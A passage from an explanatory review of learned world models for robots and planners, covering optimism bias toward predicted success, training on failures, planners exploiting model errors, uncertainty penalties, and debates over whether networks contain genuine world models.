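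The two experiments are compatible if a model mainly learns the kinds of failure it has trained on. Xu and colleagues tested this by leaving out one kind of alteration at a time. The repair still reduced optimism about weak grips and early releases when examples of them were left out. With tilted wrists left out, optimism fell from 83% to 75% on one group of failures but rose from 58% to 70% on another.

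### A cup on a physical robot

Xu and colleagues also repaired Ctrl-World, a video model, for a robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. They first used successful demonstrations to adapt the model to the scene. Then they gave it the actions from 71 failed attempts by the arm. In 65 cases, the encoding of the predicted final images was closer to that of a recorded success than to that of the recorded failure.

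The repaired model was trained on 90 failed runs, 24 altered runs that had succeeded and 31 unaltered successes. The comparison model was trained for the same number of steps on only the 31 unaltered successes. On 30 failures held out from training, the comparison model's prediction looked like a success in 27 cases and the repaired model's in 10. A model trained on the 31 unaltered and 24 altered successes still made a success-like prediction for every one of the first 15 of these failures, so the extra successful runs do not explain the difference.

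Distance between encodings is a rough way to judge a video, so three people also watched predictions for 15 failed attempts without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they saw a success in 8 videos from the model before the repair and in none from the repaired model. The distance measure had overcounted false successes, at 13 and 6, but the improvement was clear on both measures.

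Training on failures with a cup did not improve predictions for a new object, a small cube, and even failed attempts to pick up the cube itself made them only slightly more accurate. In a simulated test of Ctrl-World with ten held-out failures, the number of success-like predictions fell only from eight to six, which could be chance.

### Estimating how often a policy succeeds

A world model that predicts failures correctly could replace many trials on a real robot. The policy chooses actions based on the predicted images, the model predicts what follows, and developers count how often the task succeeds. A model biased toward predicting success makes this success rate too high, especially for a poor policy.

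Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, compared such estimates with real success rates for three policies on four tasks. Without failures in the training data, the best-fitting line was

estimated rate = 0.76 × real rate + 18.41,

with both rates in percent. A policy that really succeeded 10% of the time would thus appear to succeed 26% of the time. The researchers then replayed successful runs in a simulator with the arm shifted so that the gripper missed, and kept the runs in which the object stayed near its starting height. These missed grasps made up 10% of the data in the model's final adaptation to the robot.

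The line became 0.82 × real rate + 10.53, which gives the same policy an estimated rate of 19%. The simulated failures therefore removed nearly half of the overestimate on a real robot. The correlation between estimated and real rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, but correlation is a poor measure of overestimation, because a model that overestimated every rate by 18 points would have a correlation of 1.

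Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, train a video model on altered actions without executing them. They shift the end point of a recorded movement and have the model generate videos of the result. A second network, trained on human judgements of tens of thousands of videos, scores each generated video for visible defects, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the video model towards higher scores.

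In 160 tests with altered actions, human judges found a defect in how the robot and object interacted in 48% of the videos before this training and 6% after it. The robot in the videos followed its supplied path about as well as before. GE-Sim 2.0, another model, had a defect rate of 7.5% in the same tests, so this training is not the only way to get a similarly low rate.

This method takes far fewer resources than executing each action, but it rewards videos that look plausible, and these may still show the wrong outcome. The error is easy to see when a cup rises after the gripper has visibly missed it, but not when the cup rises after the gripper has closed on it too weakly to hold it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reward a physically wrong interaction that looks right, particularly when the view is blocked.

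Li and colleagues also used DreamTrue to estimate success rates for four policies on three simulated tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. DreamTrue's average error was 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for Ctrl-World. Of 144 attempts that failed in the simulator, DreamTrue showed 12 as successes and Ctrl-World showed 26. The two models differ in their training data and in how the action is supplied, and Li and colleagues did not run this test on DreamTrue before its training on altered actions, so the result does not isolate the effect of that training.

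Ctrl-World correctly predicted failure for 118 of those 144 attempts, or 82%. On the cup task, it had been wrong about nearly all the failures. The two tests use different methods to judge videos, but the contrast suggests how often a model wrongly predicts success depends a good deal on which failures it is tested on. A single rate for a model therefore means little without a description of the actions tested.

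### Failing for the wrong reason

A world model can also estimate the success rate correctly but predict the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same policies in seven world models and in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. People labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one, and recorded the stage of the task where it occurred.

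The models' rates for the two types of failure differed from the simulator's by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Rerunning the policies in the simulator produced differences of only 6 points, so most of the error is not random variation. In a task that involves arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of attempts in the simulator and failed to place a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would work on how the policy places blocks, although it fails more often at grasping them.

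The researchers then looked for small changes to a scene that turn success into failure. They selected 60 pairs of nearby conditions that differed in an object's position, angle or size, and whose success rates in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. They tested seven models on each pair, and the models understated the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons. For example, rotating a bottle by 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

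A strong success prior would have this effect, because a model that predicts success in both conditions shows no difference between them. A model that predicts failure in both would have the same effect. Here the scene changes and the policy chooses new actions in response, so the error could also come from images that lead the policy to act differently. These results show that the models are unreliable near the point where a policy starts to fail, but not how much of the unreliability comes from optimism bias.

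### Better predictions and better control

Better predictions of failure have not consistently made robots more successful. Cosmos Policy both chooses actions and predicts their results, so Xu and colleagues could measure how well it did each. On the four LIBERO sets, the repaired model completed 96.6% of tasks on average, the comparison model 96.8% and the original model 98.7%. These high rates left little room for improvement.

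On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, one version of the repair made the robot less successful. After 5,000 training steps on altered grasps, it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23, down from 30. This was probably because the network was also learning to reproduce the failed actions. When the researchers stopped training it to predict those actions, the robot closed the door in all 30 attempts but opened the drawer in only 20. Longer training on the altered grasps restored most of the lost performance but also removed about two thirds of the gain in sensitivity to the action.

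Xu and colleagues used RoboCasa to test whether the repaired values help a robot choose among several proposed actions, and they found no statistically reliable improvement. They did not test whether the repaired models rank policies more accurately.

Liu and colleagues improved a robot's performance by training its policy inside their world model. Before this training, the policy placed a cup on a plate in 13% of attempts and pushed a cube into a dustpan in 27%. Afterwards it succeeded in 37% and 40%, based on 30 physical attempts at each task. They then ran the improved policy on the robot, added its successes and near misses to the model's training data, and retrained the policy from its original starting point. The success rates rose to 50% and 53%. They did not train a policy in a model trained without near misses, so it is unclear how much of this gain depends on the near misses.

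In the first round of training, the policy also learned to move the gripper in front of the cube instead of pushing it from behind, because the world model wrongly predicted that this would work. The original data contained too few examples of this movement to correct the prediction. The second round corrected it with recordings of the policy trying the movement on the real robot.

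## Planning with a model that is wrong about untried actions

A planner runs its world model on a set of action sequences, takes the first action of the best-scoring sequence, and plans again from the new state. In the earlier example, the cart is at 2, the goal is 0, and the planner compares nine two-step plans. The table below shows the results for four models. An empty cell leads straight to the goal in the hopeful table and carries a large penalty in the cautious one.

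| Model | Plans tied for best | Of these, plans that really end at 0 | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1 | 1 | left |
| Hard-wired | 9 | 1 | any |
| Lookup table, hopeful | 6 | 1 | any |
| Lookup table, cautious | 1 | 0 | right |

The hard-wired model predicts that the cart will go to 3 and then 4 under every plan, so the choice depends on how the planner breaks ties. If it takes the first plan on its list and that plan is "left, left", the cart reaches the goal in two steps and the model appears to work. If it picks at random, the cart takes 51 steps on average to reach the goal. Observing the position after each step doesn't help, because all nine plans tie again from the new position.

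Engineers often add a small penalty for movement, which would break the tie in favour of "stay". The cart would then stay at 2 forever, even if the goal were 5, because the model predicts that the cart will reach 5 in three steps whatever the planner does. A trained network rarely produces exact ties, but if it nearly ignores the action, tiny errors can determine which plan the planner chooses, much as odd programs determined what Christiano's agent chose.

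The hopeful table makes "stay, stay" look as good as "left, left". If the table never changes, the planner can keep the cart at 2 indefinitely. If the planner records each result in the table and prefers plans that arrive sooner, the cart reaches the goal within four steps, because every wrong guess fills an empty cell. With the cautious table, only "right, right" avoids the penalty, so the cart moves away from the goal and then alternates between 4 and 5, as it did under the old controller.

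### Why search finds a model's errors

A planner tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Suppose 300 plans are equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed. The plan with the best score is the one with the most favourable error, which averages about 2.9 standard deviations. With nine plans, it averages about 1.5.

Untried actions make this worse because their errors are usually larger. Suppose 290 of the plans use recorded actions, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other ten use untried actions, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The planner will choose one of those ten about 99% of the time, even though the model is as likely to underrate them as to overrate them.

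Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in existing world models. They used the *cross-entropy method*, which improves its plans over repeated rounds as AnyGoal's planner does, and carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it worked. On Wall, where an agent must go through a door between two rooms, DINO-WM's plans succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the 30 rounds of the standard search.

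After 10 rounds of search, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds, only 44% did. By then the search had removed the clearly bad plans, so more of the remaining difference in predicted cost was model error.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or less. Planning again after a few actions also corrects many of these failures. With the usual procedure, which stops each search after 10 rounds, the agent solved 88% of the Wall problems by its second plan.

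The errors on Wall came mainly from faulty position labels in the training data, which made the model underestimate how far each action moves the agent. On Cube, 97% of the planned actions were within the range of the training data, and forcing the rest into that range did not reduce the failures. The planner had combined familiar actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model *exploitable* if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the true environment. The paper proves that if policies may change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or unless all policies have the same value in either the model or the environment. When the reward depends only on the cart's position, all policies have the same value in the hard-wired model,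 so it is unexploitable but useless for choosing an action.

### Penalising uncertain actions

Two methods from 2020 made caution a standard part of learning from a fixed record. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model cannot exceed its true return. In practice, MOPO trains several networks, each of which predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and uses the largest predicted spread as u.

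*MOReL* uses a threshold instead. It trains networks f₁, f₂, … from different random starting weights and computes their largest disagreement,

disc(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖.

If this exceeds the threshold, the simulated run enters the HALT state and receives a reward of −κ at every step from then on. Without this safeguard, policies trained in the model often improved at first and then got worse as training continued.

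A cautious policy can still go beyond recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues took data from a simulated cheetah that was learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. A policy trained with the penalty scored 4,017, and one trained without it scored 2,971. The penalty permits new behaviour if the networks predict its results with little spread. MOPO did less well on data from a single partly trained policy, and Yu and colleagues think this may be because the actions lacked variety.

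Researchers still use this kind of penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for physical robots. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduces that method for a four-legged robot and finds that, as expected, a stronger penalty lowered the reward in the model but brought it closer to the reward in a simulator.

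Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They treat each network as a possible version of the world and train a policy to do well on average across them. The policy uses the history of what has happened so far, so it can adapt while it is running. In their simplest example, an agent has 100 pulls on two levers, and the record contains only pulls of the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls the first lever. Their agent tries the second and keeps using whichever is better, so it loses a little if the second lever is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

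The full method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods on 33 standard datasets and set new best results on seven of them. It still uses disagreement between networks to decide when to end a simulated run.

### Networks that share a blind spot

These methods work only if the uncertainty estimate is large where the model is wrong. Suppose several networks have all learned the hard-wired rule for the cart. They all predict 3 for moving left from 2, each with a predicted spread close to zero, so MOPO and MOReL would add almost no penalty even though the prediction is off by two places. The method of Ni and colleagues would not help either, since none of its possible worlds would give a reason to try moving left.

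Networks with different starting weights may not agree like this. In the lever example, their disagreement was about ten times as large for the unrecorded lever as for the recorded one. But some designs make agreement more likely. With zero-initialised AdaLN, for example, every network starts out ignoring the action, and all of them may continue to ignore it.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested three DINO-WM predictors trained on Push-T. When they made the floor slippery partway through a run, the error in the predicted block position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the slippery ones. They attribute this to the predictors' inputs, which include the block's position but not how it responded to earlier pushes. The experiment changed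 the physics, not the choice of actions, so it is only indirect evidence about untried actions. It does show that networks can make the same mistake, and Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied set of networks to fix that.

A detector that looks for each state-action pair in the record would find the 20 empty cells on the track, whatever the networks had learned. It has to check the pair and not just the predicted state, because the hard-wired model predicts that moving left from 2 leads to position 3, which is already in the record. Tian and colleagues had this problem on Wall, where the distance from a plan's predicted end state to the nearest training state distinguished failed plans from successful ones no better than chance.

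A penalty based on an inverse-dynamics model worked better. The model infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises any mismatch with the planned actions. DINO-WM predicts only every fifth step, so the check compares sums of five actions. On Wall, the penalty raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, compared with 61% for a penalty on disagreement between five predictors. It brought no significant gain on tasks where the search had caused few failures, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

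This check would expose the hard-wired model, because the predicted move from 2 to 3 implies the action "right", which contradicts a plan to go left. The only plan without a mismatch would then be "right, right", so the cart would behave as it did with the cautious table. Caution can keep a planner away from actions with unknown results, but the model still predicts the wrong result for moving left.

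### Warning signs inside the model

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for signals that a video world model is about to go wrong. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, and trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of them. They define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what really happens. In one of their three types, the prediction ignores the action.

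To find this type, they shuffle the actions among different sequences and divide the resulting error by the normal error. If this *shuffle ratio* is below 1.1, they count the action as ignored. They then test three warning signals that don't require knowing the true outcome:

- how much a predicted frame's encoding changes when the model decodes it to an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction is still moving in the later steps of generating a frame
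- how much the prediction varies when the model generates it several times from different random noise

Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the predicted video. The signals detected ignored actions with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.89. The amount of motion alone reached 0.80 and distance from the training data 0.81, so the signals are useful but only moderately better than these simpler measures.

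None of the three signals would necessarily react to a hard-wired model, because its prediction for moving left from 2 is always the same sharp, ordinary picture of the cart at 3. The signals detect uncertain or malformed predictions, which probably accompanied ignored actions in this dataset because both are common where data are scarce. The shuffle test does work on the track, since shuffling the recorded actions causes errors in the true rule's predictions but not in the hard-wired model's. However, Subramanian's experiments showed that a ratio near 1 can also mean that the actions had no visible effect.

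Hansen and Wang also used the first signal to choose new data. They had the planner search for action sequences with the highest warning signal, ran those sequences in the simulator and added the results to the training set. They collected 50 runs per task this way and compared them with runs from other sources. The table shows results on the ten tasks left out of the original training. The planning score ranges from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

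| Added data | Planning score | Shuffle ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 1.29 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 | 1.55 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | 2.00 |
| Highest warning signal | 0.325 | 2.00 |
| Expert | 0.362 | 2.04 |
| Human play | 0.362 | 2.42 |
| All of these | 0.390 | 2.34 |

The targeted data led to better planning than random actions did, with scores within about 10% of those from the expert data. But the shuffle ratio was the same for the targeted and random data, so the advantage may come from reaching more useful states rather than from learning more about what actions do. The ratio is an imperfect guide, since it rose even when the added runs contained no actions. This was probably because the model became better at drawing the new scenes, which lowered its normal error. Each planning score also comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences could be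 due to chance.

### Choosing which action to try

An agent that can act in the world can look for the experiment that best separates the models it still considers possible. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) does this with a method called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, which picks the action expected to reduce uncertainty about the models the most. If the models are deterministic, the expected gain in bits is

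−Σ p(s′) · log₂ p(s′),

where p(s′) is the total weight of the models that predict s′. The table below applies this to three models of the track that all fit the record perfectly, with equal weights. The third is a lookup table that assumes untried actions change nothing.

| Action at 2 | True rule | Hard-wired | No-change table | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.58 bits |
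| stay | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.92 bits |
| right | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 bits |

A single move left identifies the right model. An informative state may be several steps away, so the method also plans whole sequences of actions and adds up their expected gains.

This calculation has the same weakness as the disagreement penalty. If every model under consideration is hard-wired, the expected gain is zero for all three actions. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with information from outside the world model. One network, trained on video without action labels, proposes plausible next states. An inverse-dynamics model infers an action that would lead to each, and the world model predicts the result of that action. The agent then takes the action for which the proposed and predicted states differ most.

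On the track, if the first network were trained on data from other carts moving both ways, it might generate position 1 as a successor to 2. The inverse-dynamics model would infer "left" if it had learned to rely on the change in position rather than the position itself. The hard-wired model would predict 3, so the agent would try moving left and discover the error. Across nine simulated tasks, the method needed about half as much data as existing methods, and policies that used the resulting models performed more than 22% better.

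A planner's mistakes can also help reveal and correct the model's errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly determines the true outcomes of the planner's action sequences and trains the model on them. On the track, a planner that broke ties at random would have a two-in-three chance of choosing one of the two untried actions on its first step, and the result of either would contradict the hard-wired model.

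### Exploring where mistakes are dangerous

Trying an unknown action can damage a robot or hurt someone. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) penalises uncertainty while the agent explores, and finds that a stronger penalty makes the agent stay within its safety limits more reliably but conflicts with exploration.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) takes a stricter approach, in which the agent acts only in ways that are safe under every model it still considers possible. Within that limit, it heads for states where it expects to learn something. It cannot enter safe areas that it could reach only by crossing a possibly unsafe one.

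Suppose the left end of the track is a drop instead of a stop. If we assume nothing about how the cart moves, the record fits a model in which every untried action sends the cart over the edge, so the agent cannot safely try any of them. If we know that no action moves the cart more than one place, the agent can safely try moving left from 2, because the cart must end at 1, 2 or 3 and the record contains a safe move from each. It can then move left from 1 for the same reason, and so reach the goal at 0. It cannot safely stay there, however, because the record doesn't include "stay" at 0, and that action might move the cart left, over the edge.

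## What a perfect fit says about a learned model

The true rule and the hard-wired model both fit the cart's record perfectly, so a perfect fit can't show that a system has a model of the track. Researchers disagree about what would. Some require a representation of the world inside the system, while others require only correct answers in enough situations, including ones outside the record. A complete lookup table meets the second standard but not the first, because it gives the right answer everywhere but just retrieves stored answers.

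### Representations inside a network

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a tic-tac-toe program that stores every sequence of moves with the resulting board. The program would never make a mistake, but they think it unhelpful to call it a model of the game, so their definition of a world model concerns what happens inside a network.

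Let w be the state of the world and α the process that turns it into the network's input, such as a camera. The network's earlier layers, f₁, turn the input into internal values, and its later layers, f₂, turn those into an output. The network contains a world model if

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ is a simplified description of the world and g is a simple function, usually a linear one, that reads this description off the internal values. For the cart, φ(w) could be its position. The function g has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position by itself.

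Three further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read the description directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. Otherwise the training task already required it.
- It is *causal* if the description determines some aspect of the output that varies.

An older experiment illustrates the last condition. Researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative text when they fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

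Tic-tac-toe is an awkward example for this definition. Suppose nine numbers encode each move, with a 1 for the chosen square and zeros elsewhere. A square contains a cross if the first player chose it on any of up to five turns, so adding that square's numbers from those turns shows whether it contains a cross. The board is therefore a linear function of the input, and it is also the output. With linear readouts, no program for this task could have a learned or emergent world model, whether or not it used a table. Othello is a better test because a move can flip pieces that players placed earlier.

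A larger gap in the definition concerns the hard-wired model. A network could receive photographs of the cart in varying light, work out the position, and then apply the hard-wired rule. By this definition, it could have a learned, causal world model and still ignore the action. Li and colleagues deliberately limited their conditions to the representation of states and left the effects of actions to future work.

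### Block's conversation machine

The best-known argument for looking inside a system is about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On the opposing view, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". Those include remarks that nobody happens to make, much as a world model has to cover actions that nobody has tried.

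Block imagines programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever a judge typed a remark, a machine would find a stored conversation that matched the exchange so far and type its next line. Its replies would always be sensible, but he thinks the only intelligence involved would be that of the programmers. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised a similar possibility in 1956.

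Block objects to calling a machine intelligent if it only looks up its replies, but he does not require a thinking system to work as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds work on different engineering principles, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

One response to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. If the judge makes 20 remarks and has 1,000 sensible choices each time, there are 10^60 possible series of remarks, while the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. A real system that passes a long and varied test must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block can accept this, since his claim is about what intelligence is, and a machine that is possible only in principle is enough to test that. But the response does mean that behaviour is still good evidence of intelligence in practice.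 It does not apply to the track, where a complete table has only 30 entries.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. The machine's behaviour differs in at least one way, because it has no stored replies after the hour ends.

Even if Block is right about intelligence, a table could still be a world model. A road atlas is a good model of the roads without being intelligent. A planner can use the complete table of the track because it needs only correct predictions, however the system produces them. The internals matter when nobody can test every case, because they may indicate what the system will do in the untested ones. Li and colleagues are interested in internals for a similar reason. They say that people who argue about world models often want to know whether good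 performance will extend beyond the test data.

### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a stricter test of behaviour in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. It applies to *deterministic finite automata*, which are worlds, such as the track, with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A network recovers such a world if, after any sequence of steps, it allows exactly the continuations that are possible from the state reached, so a complete table would pass.

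Checking only a model's next step can be very misleading. In one example, players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column the same probability has no information about the board, yet it suggests a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two different boards can also allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ.

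The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that a difference will appear eventually. If an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states there is some continuation that is possible from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues derive two kinds of measure from this:

- *Compression* uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The score is the share of cases in which the network correctly allows the same continuations after both.
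- *Distinction* uses two sequences that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of the shortest distinguishing continuations that the network correctly allows after one sequence and not the other.

They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them. One training set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third random walks.

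All three networks chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. The researchers then introduced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, with a fixed probability at each step. The last four columns of the table give the share of journeys that the network completed legally.

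| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Each detour is an intervention. The networks trained only on efficient driving failed when detours were introduced, while the one trained on random turns usually succeeded. Inspecting the networks' internal representations would have given little warning of these failures. A linear readout of the network trained on shortest routes identified the current intersection in 91% of cases, but that network failed on nearly all journeys with 10% detours.

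Part of the low recall comes from the training data. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The training data is a weaker explanation for the poor compression score, because the taxi's current intersection and destination normally determine the shortest remaining route, however the taxi got there.

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the network trained on random walks produced streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one. Yet the network trained on random walks still completed 97% of journeys with 50% random detours, so an incoherent map does not always make a system fail.

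Language models of the time showed a similar mismatch. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but its compression score was 0.21.

### Orbits and Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. The transformer predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

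They then continued training it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If the network had learned to use Newtonian mechanics, this should have been easy, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

The network predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly, even when given 1% of the true values. The researchers also retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula in each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Using the same search, they recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

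Another of their tests closely resembles the track. An agent on a line of up to five positions moves left, moves right or stays put, and a network predicts its next move from the earlier ones. Every network's top prediction was always legal. The researchers then retrained the networks on small datasets that labelled each position 0 or 1 at random. A network that used position to generalise would give the same label to two histories that end in the same place. On a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one, the transformer scored 0.48 on this test and an LSTM scored 0.78.

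In Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. This makes sense because they were trained to predict the next move rather than the whole board.

Two papers from 2026 challenge the orbit result. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that retraining destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear readout of one of its layers. On 50 test sets outside the training conditions, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91. With the whole network retrained, it was 0.05. A linear readout of the raw input reached 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to read. The retraining data contained only one star mass, and Internò and colleagues suggest that this led the network to discard information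 about speed and distance.

Retraining can also make a network look better than it was, because a good score may reflect what the network learned during the test. On a simulated supernova, which the networks predicted poorly, readouts from unchanged networks were nearly useless, but retraining the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead blame the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. A linear readout of the symbols' encodings explained 86% of the variation in position.

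Liu and colleagues switched to ordinary numerical coordinates in a simpler setting with one planet and one time interval. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. The table gives the share of variation that a linear readout explained.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

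Over a short interval, Newton's equations determine the next position from the last two, so a network given only two positions benefits from computing the force. A network given 100 can fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The networks given longer histories predicted more accurately, but their representations were less Newtonian.

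The difference should matter if something pushes the planet into a new orbit. A network that uses the last two positions could adjust after two observations, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would probably mix the old orbit with the new one for much longer. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and their training data contain no such pushes.

Their result also makes the first challenge less conclusive. Internò and colleagues' readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the force, so it explained about 83% of the variation. The figure for Liu and colleagues' ellipse-fitting networks was about 90%, though on simpler data. A readable force is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the force to predict orbits. To test Li and colleagues' causal condition, researchers would change the encoded force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

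The presence of this information is also consistent with the original finding about generalisation, because the network may have encoded the force but failed to apply it when it learned a new task from limited data.

### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good at achieving goals, its choices determine an accurate model of its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent observes the full state and chooses its actions without randomness.

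A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then taking a particular action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

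|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals that cannot both succeed. On the track, we could offer these:

- Move left now. Later, go to position 2, move left and arrive at 1.
- Move right now. Later, go to position 2, move left and arrive anywhere except 1.

Only the first can succeed, so an agent with any δ below 1 must start by moving left. From that move we can learn what happens when the cart moves left from 2, even if we never see the cart do it.

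If the wheels sometimes slip, we can estimate how often a move succeeds from the agent's bets on repeated attempts. The agent has to move left from 2 ten times, returning to 2 between attempts, and bets either that at most r attempts will succeed or that more than r will. As we raise r, the best agent switches to "at most r" once that outcome is more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, the agent switches at r = 7, from which we can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts give a narrower range.

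For a transition with P = 0.5, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.075. An agent with n = 1,001 and δ = 0.9 gives almost the same bound, 0.071, although it may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. Competence at long sequences can make up for a high failure rate. For a rare outcome with P = 0.01, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may not distinguish this outcome from an impossible one.

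The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent always chooses perfectly, its choices give no useful bound on the transition probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became competent at longer goals.

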